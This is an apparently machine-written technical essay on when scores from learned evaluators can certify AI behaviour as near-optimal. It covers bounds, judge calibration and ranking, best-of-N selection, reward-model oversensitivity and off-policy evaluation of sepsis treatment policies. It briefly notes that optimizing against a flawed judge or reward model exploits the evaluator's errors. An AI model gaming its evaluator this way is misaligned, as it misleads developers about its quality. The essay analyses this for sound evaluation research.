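# Learned evaluators and the certification of near-optimal AI behaviour

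## What it takes to certify behaviour as near-optimal

A learned evaluator is a trained model that scores behaviour. Developers use these scores to train AI systems, choose between versions and report how good the result is. In their reports, developers often make the stronger claim that behaviour with a very high score must be close to the best possible. For most tasks nobody can compute the best possible behaviour, so the claim can't be checked by direct comparison. It has to rest on an argument with several parts that can fail separately.

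A policy is a rule, usually a trained model, that decides what to do in each situation. Chess programs and chatbots are both policies. The true value of a policy π, written V(π), is how good its behaviour is by the standard that matters, such as games won or patients cured, regardless of the score the behaviour receives. The optimum, V*, is the highest true value that any behaviour allowed in the task could reach. The optimality gap, which many papers call regret, is V* − V(π). A policy is near-optimal if its gap is at most some small amount ε.

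Dann, Li and colleagues (2019) use this definition in *Policy Certificates* for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. True value is then a policy's expected total reward. They point out that the gap stays hidden while the policy runs, because an operator sees the rewards that come in but has no record of those a perfect policy would have collected.

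Learned evaluators come in three main kinds. A value network estimates the expected outcome from a given situation, like the bar in a chess broadcast that shows which side is ahead. A reward model is trained on human preferences, such as people's choices between two chatbot replies to the same recipe request. After training on thousands of these choices, it can score replies that no person has read. A language-model judge is a language model instructed to grade or compare outputs, for example by marking a company's customer-service replies out of ten.

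### Four claims that sound alike

"Better than its rivals", "better than humans", "high-scoring" and "near-optimal" are different claims, and only the last one is about the optimality gap.

Programs for chess and Go show how far apart they can be. The strongest ones beat every human and every earlier program. Haque, Husna and colleagues, in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, nevertheless give a simple reason to think that their play is imperfect. When such a program plays against itself, Black wins some games and White wins others. Under perfect play that cannot happen, because either the same side would win every time or every game would be a draw. The self-play record therefore proves that mistakes occur, though it leaves their size open, and for full games of chess or Go Haque and colleagues hold that nobody can estimate how close to perfect the programs are. (Experts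 once thought the best programs for the board game Awari almost perfect, until a complete solution of the game let them check.)

Whether an agent is "better than humans" depends heavily on which humans it is compared with. Researchers who train agents on old Atari video games usually use a set of human reference scores from an early paper in the field. For the game Alien, the reference score is 7,127.7 points, which *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses. *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) lists the human world record for Alien as 251,916. On the customary scale, where random play is 0% and the human reference score is 100%, that record is roughly 3,650%. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) put the world records for 58 games on the same scale and found a median of about 4,400%, compared with 200% for Rainbow, a leading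 agent of the time. An agent could therefore double the reference score on most games and still score far below the best human players.

Even the human record is only a lower bound on the optimum. Agent57, a later program, beat the human record on Alien with a score of about 297,600, and nobody has shown that this is the highest possible score. Across the 57 games that *Learnable Behavior Control* covers, Agent57 beat 18 human records and the paper's own agent beat 24.

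A benchmark's scoring rule can also hide the gap between a high score and optimal behaviour. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions, and its score depends on how many actions a player needs. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, compares the count on each level with that of a middling human player and gives no further credit once the machine is 15% more efficient. If the human needs 20 actions, a machine that finishes in 17 earns the same score as one that finishes in 2. The cap keeps one unusual level from dominating the average, but it also allows a machine to earn a full score while wasting many actions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored as much as 99.9% in September 2026 with software that preserves its reasoning between moves, and 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software.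 At its highest reasoning setting, with reasoning preserved, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This is strong evidence that it played better than the typical human tested, but the calculation does not include the fewest actions that would have sufficed. The benchmark has this limitation even though it counts actions exactly and has no learned evaluator that could misjudge them.

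### Two bounds

Suppose a policy has a true value of 70. If the optimum is 72, the gap is 2 and further work on the policy is hardly worthwhile. If the optimum is 140, the policy achieves half of what it could. A judge could give it 9.6 out of 10 in either case, because the judge grades the behaviour it is given, which is the same in both. Measuring the policy's value more precisely would not help distinguish the two cases.

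What does help is a pair of bounds. Let L be a number that the policy's true value certainly reaches, and U a number that no behaviour can exceed. Then

V* − V(π) ≤ U − L.

With a lower bound of 68 and an upper bound of 75, the policy is at most 7 below optimal. The true gap may well be smaller, and the policy may even be optimal. The 7 measures what remains unproven, so it can shrink because the policy improves or because someone finds a better bound for the same policy.

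In practice, both bounds usually come from samples and hold only with some probability. Mak, Morton and Wood (1999), in *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, address this case for planning problems with random costs or demands. They bound the candidate plan's value from one side and the optimum from the other, then add the two chances of error. If each bound fails at most 2.5% of the time, both hold at least 95% of the time. Any method can produce the candidate plan, including a rule of thumb with no theory behind it.

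The two bounds are not equally hard to get. The lower bound concerns one policy, which is available for inspection. The upper bound concerns every policy, including those nobody has thought of. *Ask to Learn* (2026) makes this explicit in its mathematics. A policy π is ε-optimal if the optimal policy beats it by no more than ε, but the optimal policy is unknown, so the paper replaces this with a condition on all policies at once:

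V(π′) − V(π) ≤ ε for every allowed policy π′.

The algorithm in *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025) has the same requirement. To decide when to stop collecting data, it needs both a good policy and an upper bound on the optimal value that it can compute from its data. That upper bound must hold for the value of every policy. Checking policies one by one is impractical even in tiny problems. With 20 situations and 3 possible actions in each, there are about 3.5 billion policies that always act the same way in the same situation. Some problems have enough structure to yield an upper bound without such a search, but for others nobody knows how to get a useful one.

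### Certificates and evidence

Computer scientists use "certificate" in a strict sense. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) defines it as an easily checked proof that one particular output of a program is correct. One of its examples is a program that tests whether the points of a network can be divided into two groups so that no link joins two points in the same group. If they can, the division itself is the certificate. If they can't, the certificate is a closed loop of linked points, odd in number, because the points around such a loop cannot alternate between two groups. The person checking the certificate does not have to trust the program or know how it works.

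McConnell and colleagues contrast this with testing, which means running the program on inputs whose correct answers are known. Tests can raise confidence a good deal, but they cover only the cases somebody tried. Most of the evidence people offer for the quality of AI behaviour is of this kind, such as a high benchmark score, a win rate, or a judge's agreement with human graders on a sample.

A certificate of near-optimality is a checkable statement that the gap is at most a stated amount, together with its assumptions and its probability of error. This is looser than the wedding example, to a degree that varies. *Assessing Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs via Sampling* (Bayraksan and Morton, 2009) distinguishes three forms. The strongest is that a solution lies within 1% of the optimal value, without qualification. A weaker one is that the chance of its being worse than that is at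 most 5%. The weakest, and the usual one in stochastic programming, is that this chance is approximately 5%, with an approximation that becomes good as the sample grows. Finding out how large a sample is enough then requires trials on problems whose optimum is known.

A certificate can also be sound but useless. If total reward in a task runs from 0 to 100, then "the gap is at most 100" is true of every policy. Dann and colleagues therefore require certificates to tighten as the learning program gathers data. Before each round, the program issues a certificate that gives a range for the policy's expected reward and an upper limit on its gap. In their medical example, each round is one patient, and a doctor can step in if the certified quality for that patient is too low. The guarantee covers problems with a finite number of states and actions. The version for patients who differ also assumes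 that rewards and outcomes depend linearly on the patient's data, which a real clinic would have to justify.

Empty certificates also occur in practice. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) studies a related problem: how much of the grading of AI agents can safely be left to a language-model judge. Two standard statistical methods certified none of the grading on any of the paper's seven datasets, while another could certify more than was justified. The paper supports its own method with simulations where the truth is known and checks on held-out data where it is not.

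### The certification argument

The step from a high score to near-optimal behaviour needs four premises.

Premise 1: The score follows true value over the behaviours compared.

Premise 2: The score still follows true value for behaviour that somebody picked because it scored high.

Premise 3: There is a sound upper bound on what any behaviour could achieve.

Premise 4: The tests that support the evaluator carry over to the behaviour in question.

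Suppose the developers of the policy that the judge scored 9.6 checked the judge against experts and found that a score of 9.6 corresponds to a true value of about 72, and rarely to one below 68. Premises 1, 2 and 4 justify using 68 as the lower bound for this policy, and premise 3 gives the upper bound of 75. The gap is therefore at most 7, but this conclusion depends on all four premises.

Premise 1 requires more than a correct ranking. A judge could put a thousand essays in perfect order, and the top essay might still be far worse than the best one anyone could write. If the ranking included every allowed behaviour, its top item would be the optimum and Premise 3 would be unnecessary, but that is rarely the case. Bounding the gap from the optimum requires knowing how far the true value can fall below what the score suggests. *Monotonic Reference-Free Refinement for Autoformalization* (2026),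 a paper on translating mathematics into a language that computers can check, assumes such a limit. It takes the combined score of several language-model judges, subtracts a margin, and treats the result as a lower bound on true quality. The margin has to cover calibration errors, the tendency of judges to err together, and drift between the data on which the judges were checked and the data at hand. The paper states this assumption openly, which most papers don't, but its guarantee holds only if the margin is large enough to cover these errors.

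Behaviour picked for its score needs a premise of its own, because picking it that way can make the score overstate its quality. Bayraksan and Morton show this with a small example that involves no learned evaluator. Every decision has a true value of exactly zero, and the observations are random noise. The sample average for a decision fixed in advance is an unbiased estimate of zero, but the decision that looks best on the sample always looks better than zero, by about 0.08 on average with 100 observations of standard normal noise. A learned evaluator adds errors that do not average out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues that a judge which is occasionally wrong is usable until it has the final word over thousands of rounds of automatic improvement, which will find its mistakes and build on them. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes the same problem for reward models,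 where training against the score worsens the quality it was meant to track.

Premise 4 can fail even without selection. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) treats a judge's verdicts as noisy labels and uses a small set of trusted labels to estimate how often the judge passes good answers and how often it passes bad ones. Suppose these rates are 90% and 20%. If the judge then passes 76% of a model's answers, we can calculate that 80% of them are good. But suppose the new answers are more polished than those in the trusted set, and the judge passes 50% of the bad ones instead of 20%. The same 76% pass rate now means that only 65% of the answers are good, and the change could not be detected from the judge's output.

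### Measuring true value directly

The evaluator is unnecessary if one can play a game to the end a few thousand times and count the wins. The count estimates true value directly, so Premises 1, 2 and 4 are no longer needed. The estimate is then subject only to ordinary sampling error, provided that the policy and playing conditions stay fixed and that none of the games were used to choose the policy, which would bring back the selection problem. Certifying the policy as near-optimal still requires an upper bound.

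In Klondike, the card game most people know as Solitaire, most cards start face down, and *Lower Bounding Klondike Solitaire with Monte-Carlo Planning* reports that very little is known about the odds of winning. In *Playing Klondike Solitaire variants with stochastic simulations*, Milas (2025) wrote a program that plays under the normal rules and won up to 44.40% of games in the version where the player draws three cards at a time. That win rate alone doesn't show whether the program plays well.

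Blake and Gent (2019) give an upper bound on the win rate in *The Winnability of Klondike Solitaire and Many Other Patience Games*. Using a solver that knows the position of every card and searches for a winning sequence of moves, they estimated that 81.945% of deals are winnable, give or take 0.084 points. A player who cannot see the hidden cards cannot win more than that share of games over the long run, because the remaining deals are unwinnable. Milas's program is therefore at most about 38 percentage points below optimal play, before allowing for sampling error in its own win rate. Over 1,000 games, for instance, that error would be about 3 points either way. In the easier version, where the player draws one card at a time, the program won 63.20% of games and 90.480% of deals are winnable, so the gap is at most about 27 points.

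Those bounds are valid but wide. Part of the 38 points surely comes from not seeing the cards, which no amount of skill could make up for, and part may come from bad play. Nobody knows the best win rate possible without seeing the cards, so nobody can yet say how many of the 38 points come from each.

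## How errors in a score turn into lost value

Premise 1 requires the score to follow true value over the behaviours compared. No learned evaluator does this exactly, so the practical issue is how much value we can lose when the score is wrong. That depends heavily on what we know about the errors, and a limit on the largest error is far more useful than a low average error.

### One decision

Suppose an evaluator scores a list of options, and every score lies within e of the option's true value. Someone takes the option with the highest score. Call that option a, and call the truly best option on the list b. The true value of a is at least its score minus e. Its score is at least as high as b's, because a came out on top, and b's score is at least b's true value minus e. Writing S for the score and V for the true value,

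V(a) ≥ S(a) − e ≥ S(b) − e ≥ V(b) − 2e.

The chosen option is therefore at most 2e worse than the best option on the list. If a judge marks essays out of 100 and is never wrong by more than 3 marks, the essay it scores highest is at most 6 marks worse than the best one.

Losing the full 2e takes some bad luck, because the score has to be too high by e for a and too low by e for b. An evaluator that gives everything 20 points too many picks perfectly, since equal errors cancel in a comparison. (Its score would still be useless as a lower bound on true value, because it would put that bound 20 points too high.)

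Like a perfect ranking, the guarantee covers only the options that were scored. The optimality gap is the sum of the gap between the optimum and the best scored option and the gap between that option and the one chosen. The 2e bound limits only the second part. For best-of-N, which generates N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, the guarantee therefore covers only those N candidates, even when e is zero.

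### Why a small average error is not enough

Developers rarely know the largest error. They usually calculate an average error from a test set with trusted labels, and this average can be very low even when the option with the highest score is a very bad choice. For example, if 999 of 1,000 options are worth 0.5 and are scored correctly, but the last is worth 0 and has a score of 1, the average error is 0.001. Picking the option with the highest score then loses 0.5, which is all of the available value.

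Testing would probably miss the problem too. A random sample of 100 of these options leaves out the bad one 90% of the time, and the evaluator then appears perfect.

An average error gives a weaker guarantee, which gets worse as the list gets longer. The loss cannot exceed the sum of all the errors on the list, which is the average error times the number of candidates. Suppose a judge's average error is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the candidates come from the same source as the test set. With four candidates, picking the top score loses at most 0.2 on average. With 20, the limit is 1, the whole scale, so it rules out no loss. As the list grows, the outcome depends increasingly on errors among the highest scores.

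### Decisions in sequence

A program that plays chess or treats a patient makes many decisions in a row, and each one changes the situation for the next. The program can use a value network to choose each action. It adds the immediate reward for each possible action to the network's score for the situation that follows, then takes the action with the highest total. Researchers call this a greedy policy. They usually apply a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t times its size.

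Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved a limit on what such a policy can lose. If the network's score for every situation is within e of the value under perfect play, then the greedy policy's total reward, from any starting point, falls short of the optimum by at most

2γe / (1 − γ).

The proof extends the one-step argument. Let L be the policy's largest loss from any situation. In the situation where that loss occurs, the network's errors can lead the policy to choose an action that is worse by at most 2γe, where the factor γ appears because the network scores situations one step ahead. The further loss from the next situation is at most L, which is discounted to γL. So L ≤ 2γe + γL, and solving for L gives the bound. If the network scores actions directly, the bound becomes 2e / (1 − γ). When γ = 0, only the present decision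 counts, and this bound equals the earlier 2e.

The result, a slight improvement on one that Dimitri Bertsekas published in 1987, is still in use. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves the same bound for decision-makers who care about risk as well as average reward.

The bound on the loss can be very large because it divides by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, total reward runs from 0 to 100. If a network's error is at most 1 point, or 1% of this scale, the bound is 198 points. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions the same 198% and calls the bound "pessimistic but finite". In this task, however, no policy could lose more than 100 points, so the bound is uninformative. To certify a gap of 5 points, the network's largest error would have to be about 0.025,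 or one part in 4,000. Certification is much easier for shorter tasks. With γ = 0.9, total reward runs from 0 to 10, and an error of 0.1, again 1% of the scale, gives a bound of 1.8.

Small errors in a value network can ruin a policy, so the large bound is not just the result of a crude proof. Suppose there are two rooms and γ = 0.99. In room A, the program can stay for a reward of 0.02 or move to room B for a reward of 1. Room B then gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. Under perfect play, both rooms are worth 100, but the value network scores A at 100.5 and B at 99.5, an error of 0.5 each. Using these scores, the program values staying at 0.02 + 0.99 × 100.5 = 99.515 and moving at 1 + 0.99 × 99.5 = 99.505, so it stays. It faces the same choice with the same scores at every later step, so it never leaves, and its discounted total reward is 2 out of a possible 100.

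Real networks usually do better than this, because their errors seldom push the program toward a worse choice at every step. A certificate that relied on this pattern would need separate evidence that it holds for the task at hand, since it has only been observed in typical cases.

Singh and Yee also cover approximate rewards, such as those supplied by a reward model. If each reward may be wrong by up to α, the bound on lost value grows by 2α / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of up to 0.05 per step adds 10 points out of 100 to the bound.

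Their paper contains two warnings that matter for certification. First, nobody can calculate e without knowing the value of perfect play, which is unknown, so they offer a substitute that can be calculated, now known as the Bellman residual. Second, a small loss in discounted reward can hide complete failure. Suppose the only reward is 1 point for reaching a goal 50 steps away, and γ is 0.9. Perfect play is then worth about 0.005, so a policy that never reaches the goal is only that far from optimal.

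### Calibration, correlation and ranking

For open-ended work such as chatbot replies, developers can't establish an upper limit on a score's error, so they report other statistics. A score is calibrated if it is right on average at each level, so that replies scoring 0.7 have a mean true value of 0.7. Correlation measures how closely scores and true values rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. Ranking statistics measure only whether scores put replies in the right order, and a given choice depends only on the order of the options in it.

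A judge can be good at calibration and bad at ranking, or the reverse. If the average reply is worth 0.6, a judge that gives every reply 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help choose between them. A judge that gives 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 to replies worth 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 ranks them perfectly, though its scores are far too high.

A judge's scores can correlate strongly with the true values of replies and still not help anyone choose between two replies to the same question. Suppose two replies to an easy question are worth 0.9 and 0.8, and two replies to a hard question are worth 0.3 and 0.2. The judge gives the easy pair 0.8 and 0.9, and the hard pair 0.2 and 0.3. The correlation over all four replies is about 0.95 because the scores separate the easy question from the hard one, but the judge ranks the worse reply higher on both questions.

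Developers can often repair calibration with a modest number of trusted labels. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) used a cheap language-model judge to estimate the average quality of several chatbots, treating scores from the stronger model GPT-5 as the truth. The ranges they calculated from the judge's raw scores should have contained the true average 95% of the time, but in 50 repetitions they never did. After they adjusted the scores with a small set of labels and allowed for the uncertainty in that adjustment, the ranges contained the true average about 95% of the time.

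Such an adjustment does little to improve the choice between replies. If it preserves the order of the scores, as the standard methods do, the top-scoring reply stays the same, except where scores were tied. A developer can learn from the adjusted score that this reply is probably worth 0.6 rather than 0.9.

### Choosing among four replies

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much these errors matter, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people question anonymous chatbots. Each prompt had four serious replies. Two came from the same version of Meta's Llama model, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama. GPT-5 scored each reply from 0 to 100, and the highest-scoring reply won, with ties broken at random.

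The correlation between the judge's scores and the reference labels was 0.47 across all replies, but only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the labels. The overall correlation therefore mainly reflects agreement about which prompts received good replies, as in the example of the easy and hard questions.

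To measure the effect on choices, Landesberg calculated how much of the possible gain the judge recovered:

recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best pick − random pick),

where each term is the average label of the replies picked. If random picks averaged 0.70 and the best picks 0.90, a judge with 50% recovery would average 0.80. GPT-5 recovered 21.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 18.9% to 23.3%. It found the reply with the best label 31.6% of the time, and a random pick would do so 25% of the time.

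Most of the loss comes from the weak correlation within prompts, and ties account for part of the rest. The judge used only about 20 different scores, so two replies to the same prompt tied in about 67% of comparisons. In 99% of prompts, at least two replies shared the top score, and the choice between them was random. In an idealised model with normally distributed quality and noise and no ties, recovery would equal the correlation within prompts, or 27%. Ties and other departures from that model lowered recovery by about 6 percentage points.

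The origin of the reference labels is unclear. They are scores between 0 and 1 that came with the released data, and Landesberg uses them without stating who or what produced them. A remark in the appendix implies that they are human judgements. But Landesberg and Narayan, working with what appear to be the same prompts and chatbots, took their labels from GPT-5, the judge in Landesberg's later study. They also reported that GPT-5 could not run at temperature zero, the setting that makes output most repeatable, whereas the later study says its GPT-5 judge ran at that setting. These descriptions are hard to reconcile. The 21.0% therefore measures how well the judge's choices match the stored scores, and it may be a poor guide to how often GPT-5 finds the reply that people would prefer.

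The general pattern does not depend on those labels. On 512 mathematics problems, where each answer is simply right or wrong, the correlation was 0.38 overall and 0.30 within problems, and recovery was 30%. The study also tried five other judges on 500 of the Chatbot Arena prompts:

| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
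| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation is higher than the correlation within prompts for every judge. GPT-5.2 does far better than the other four. It may be the best judge, but a closely related model would also do well if GPT-5 had produced the labels. These are no longer the strongest models, and newer ones may well choose better. Even then, the overall correlation would not be a safe measure. Landesberg sketches a proof that any overall correlation between 0 and 1 is compatible with any recovery from 0% to 100%.

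The choice of test replies can also make a judge look better than it is. The dataset contains a fifth, deliberately bad reply to each prompt. When Landesberg included it, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling the four serious replies apart. To claim that a policy is close to the best, a developer needs a judge that can separate good replies from slightly better ones, and a test full of bad replies barely measures that ability.

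In one test on 7,000 pairs of replies, asking the judge to compare the two replies directly, instead of scoring each on its own, raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2% and cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9%. Where separate scores had tied but the labels differed, direct comparison nearly always gave a verdict and agreed with the labels 78.5% of the time, so the judge could often distinguish replies it had scored equally. The 7,000 pairs include 500 easy ones with a deliberately bad reply, which raise the overall recovery figures.

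The advantage disappeared in a stricter test, where the judge compared every pair among four replies. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26.2% with separate scores and 12.3% with comparisons. On only 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 79.8% and 68.6%. GPT-5's separate scores had recovered just 21.0% in the main experiment, and the study does not explain the difference. With so few prompts and so large a discrepancy, these results are weak evidence about which method is better for choosing among four replies.

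### Different scores for equally good answers

Reward models produce finely graded scores, so they almost never give two answers the same score. This can also be a fault, because many questions have several equally good answers. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah are both correct answers, since Djokovic won the men's singles that year and Farah won the men's doubles with a partner. A widely used reward model, Skywork V1, gives Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3. It gives −18.8 to Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, so it ranks a wrong answer above Farah.

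Viswanathan and colleagues call this oversensitivity, and they measure it separately from the ability to tell good answers from bad. Discriminative ability is the share of pairs of unequal answers in which the better one scores higher. Specificity is the share of pairs of equally good answers in which both receive the same score. Both measures allow a small tolerance, set here at a tenth of the spread of scores for the prompt. On prompts with several correct answers, Skywork V1 scored 99.2% on discriminative ability and 42.4% on specificity. The other three reward models tested had specificities between 35% and 45%. All four therefore scored one of two equally good answers clearly above the other more than half the time. The calculation treats all correct answers to a prompt as equally good, which is reasonable when the prompt asks for a Wimbledon winner but would be doubtful for essays.

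A reward model can give different scores to equally good answers even if it always scores better answers above worse ones. Suppose quality comes in whole levels, and the reward is the level plus a random-looking error of less than half a level. Every answer at level 3 then scores above 2.5 and every answer at level 2 scores below it, so the order is right. But two answers at level 3 may score 2.6 and 3.4. If the errors are spread evenly and we ignore differences of up to a tenth of a level, 81% of pairs of equally good answers receive different scores. Most benchmarks for reward models are built on the assumption that one answer is better than the rest, so this model would get full marks on them.

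Training makes the invented differences matter because a policy can learn to produce whatever earns the extra reward. Viswanathan and colleagues built a reward model mostly from examples of correctly followed instructions, but 20% of the examples favoured cautious wording between equally correct answers. The policy trained on its scores filled its answers with "possibly" and got worse at following instructions. The researchers propose estimating how uncertain each score is and giving the same reward to answers that the reward model cannot reliably tell apart. In 24 comparisons with real reward models, this gave clearly better results in 10 and significantly worse results in none, though all the training runs used one small Llama model and one training method. Merging scores also hides some real differences. For one reward model, specificity rose from 41% to 79% while discriminative ability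 fell from 97% to 83%.

A higher score is weak evidence that one answer is closer to the best possible than another, unless the difference is larger than the differences between equally good answers. The answer "Djokovic" scores 18 points more than "Farah", though neither can be improved. Similarly, a new version of a chatbot may score higher than the old one only because it has moved from one kind of excellent answer to another.

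A tester can also check the 2e guarantee with pairs of answers known to be equally good, without knowing how good they are. If the scores of two such answers differ by d, at least one score must be wrong by d/2 or more, so 2e is at least d. Equal scores for unequal answers also give a lower bound on e. If a judge gives the same score to replies worth 0.90 and 0.68, e is at least 0.11, and breaking the tie in favour of the worse reply loses 0.22.

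Even if a reward model's points are arbitrary, no conversion that preserves their order can map Djokovic's −1.3 and Farah's −19.3 to the same true value without also giving that value to the wrong answer, Jack Sock, whose −18.8 lies between them.

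## Judging a policy from past records

Off-policy evaluation uses past records to estimate the value of a policy that nobody has run. A hospital, for example, cannot test a new policy on thousands of patients the way a program can test one on thousands of games of Solitaire, but it has years of records of what its doctors did and which patients survived. If the estimate is sound, its lower end can serve as the lower bound L that a certificate needs.

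### Reweighting the records

Suppose a hospital has records of 200 patients, 100 mildly ill and 100 severely ill. Its doctors gave a drug to 20 of the mildly ill patients and 80 of the severely ill ones.

| | Got the drug | Survivors | No drug | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20 | 19 | 80 | 72 |
| Severe | 80 | 48 | 20 | 6 |

Patients who got the drug did better in both groups. In the mild group, 95% of treated patients survived, compared with 90% of untreated patients. In the severe group, 60% survived with the drug and 30% without it. Yet if we ignore severity, the drug looks harmful, because 67 of the 100 treated patients survived, compared with 78 of the 100 untreated patients. This happens because the doctors gave the drug mostly to the patients most likely to die. Statisticians call severity a confounder because it affects both the treatment and the outcome.

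Importance weighting can estimate the value of a policy that gives everyone the drug. It weights each record by the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded treatment, divided by the probability that the doctors would. A treated mild patient gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, a treated severe patient gets 1/0.8 = 1.25, and untreated patients get 0. The weighted number of survivors is 19 × 5 + 48 × 1.25 = 155 out of 200, or 77.5%. This is the right answer, halfway between the survival rates of treated mild patients (95%) and treated severe patients (60%). The same calculation for a policy that never gives the drug yields 60%.

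When treatment involves several decisions, the weights for the separate decisions multiply. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, write the weight of one patient's record as

w = product over all steps t of π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_D(aₜ | sₜ),

where sₜ is the patient's condition at step t, aₜ is the recorded treatment, π is the new policy and π_D is the doctors' policy. The estimated value is the average of w times the patient's total reward. Given the right probabilities and enough patients, it converges on the true value.

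In practice researchers also have to estimate the doctors' probabilities, and small mistakes can matter a lot. If doctors choose a treatment 5% of the time and the estimate is 1%, a record of that treatment counts 100 times instead of 20.

### Predicting outcomes and correcting the predictions

The other basic method is to fit a model that predicts the outcome for each combination of patient and treatment, and then average its predictions for the treatments that the new policy would choose. With several decisions, researchers can fit the model backwards, starting with the last decision, where the records contain the outcome. For the decision before it, they train the model to predict the immediate reward plus its own prediction for the next situation, assuming that the new policy decides there. They repeat this step back to the first decision.

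This uses every record, so the estimate varies much less from one sample to another. But the model can be badly wrong about treatments that few patients received. Gottesman and colleagues give an example from sepsis, an infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Their reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death, with a discount of 0.95 for every four-hour step. The average stay was 13 steps, so even if every patient survived, the average value would be about 50. Their model simulated how patients' conditions change, and it estimated a learned policy's value at about 70. To reach that, the policy would have to save everyone and get them out of intensive care within about a day.

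Doubly robust estimation combines the two methods by using the weighted records to correct the model's prediction. In the example with 200 patients, suppose a model predicts that 90% of mild and 70% of severe patients would survive with the drug, so its estimate for treating everyone is 80%. Among the 20 treated mild patients, the model predicts 18 survivors, and there were 19. Among the 80 treated severe patients, it predicts 56, and there were 48. Weighting these errors gives a correction of 1 × 5 − 8 × 1.25 = −5 survivors out of 200, or −2.5 percentage points, which brings the estimate to the correct 77.5%.

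For a sequence of decisions, the calculation runs from the last step to the first:

Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + wₜ (rₜ + γDₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)).

Here V̂ is the model's prediction for the new policy in situation sₜ, Q̂ is its prediction for the recorded treatment, wₜ is the weight for that single step, rₜ is the reward and γ is the discount factor. The bracketed term is the model's error at that step. These errors average to zero if the model is right, whatever the weights, and the correction removes the model's mistakes on average if the weights are right. The estimate therefore needs only one of the two to be right, which explains the name, but it has no such protection when both are wrong.

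### Coverage

All three methods depend on coverage. Records cover a policy if, in every situation the policy would meet, doctors sometimes made the choice that the policy would make. In symbols, π_D(a | s) must be above zero wherever π(a | s) is. Where this fails, the importance weight divides by zero, the fitted model must extrapolate, and the doubly robust method has no records to correct the model's estimate. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out that medical records contain only a limited sample of the possible combinations of condition and treatment.

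Even when the records meet the coverage condition, too few of them may match the new policy to give a reliable estimate. Suppose the new policy is deterministic, and the doctors' decision matches its choice with probability 0.5 at each of ten steps. The chance that a record matches throughout is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so 10,000 patients leave about ten usable records. Each counts 1,024 times. If 13 records happen to match and 11 of those patients survived, the estimated survival rate is 11 × 1,024 / 10,000, or 113%.

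Researchers avoid such impossible results by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which gives 11/13, or 85%. This method, called weighted importance sampling, introduces some bias but keeps the estimate within the possible range. Even with 10,000 patients on file, a hospital would learn only about as much about this policy as it would from trying it on 13 people. A standard 95% confidence interval for 11 survivors out of 13 runs from about 55% to 98%.

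The records must also include every important confounder. If the table above had left out severity, doctors would seem to have treated everyone with probability 0.5, and the estimates would be 67% for always giving the drug and 78% for never giving it. Always giving the drug is actually better, and adding more patients would not correct the error. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can establish that the data contain all the confounders. People who know the disease have to make that judgement. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) found that learned policies were biased against aggressive treatment, because the patients who receive it die more often.

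### The AI Clinician

Doctors treat sepsis partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but the doses they give vary widely. In 2018, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, presented a program that learned its doses from hospital records. The program, called the AI Clinician, became the best-known case of off-policy evaluation in medicine.

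The team developed it on 17,083 admissions to five intensive care units at a Boston teaching hospital, taken from the public database MIMIC-III. They described each patient by 48 variables in four-hour steps, for up to 72 hours, and sorted these descriptions into 750 groups of similar conditions. They divided the doses of each of the two treatments into five levels, which makes 25 combinations. They then built a model of how sepsis develops by counting how often patients moved from one group to another after each combination. They set the reward at +100 for survival and −100 for death, and used a standard algorithm to find the policy with the highest expected reward in this model.

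The team repeated the process 500 times with different groupings of the data and kept the policy with the best lower confidence limit on the 20% of records held back for validation. Because they chose the policy by its score on those records, that score probably overstated how well the policy would perform. They then tested the chosen policy on a separate database with 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive care units across the United States.

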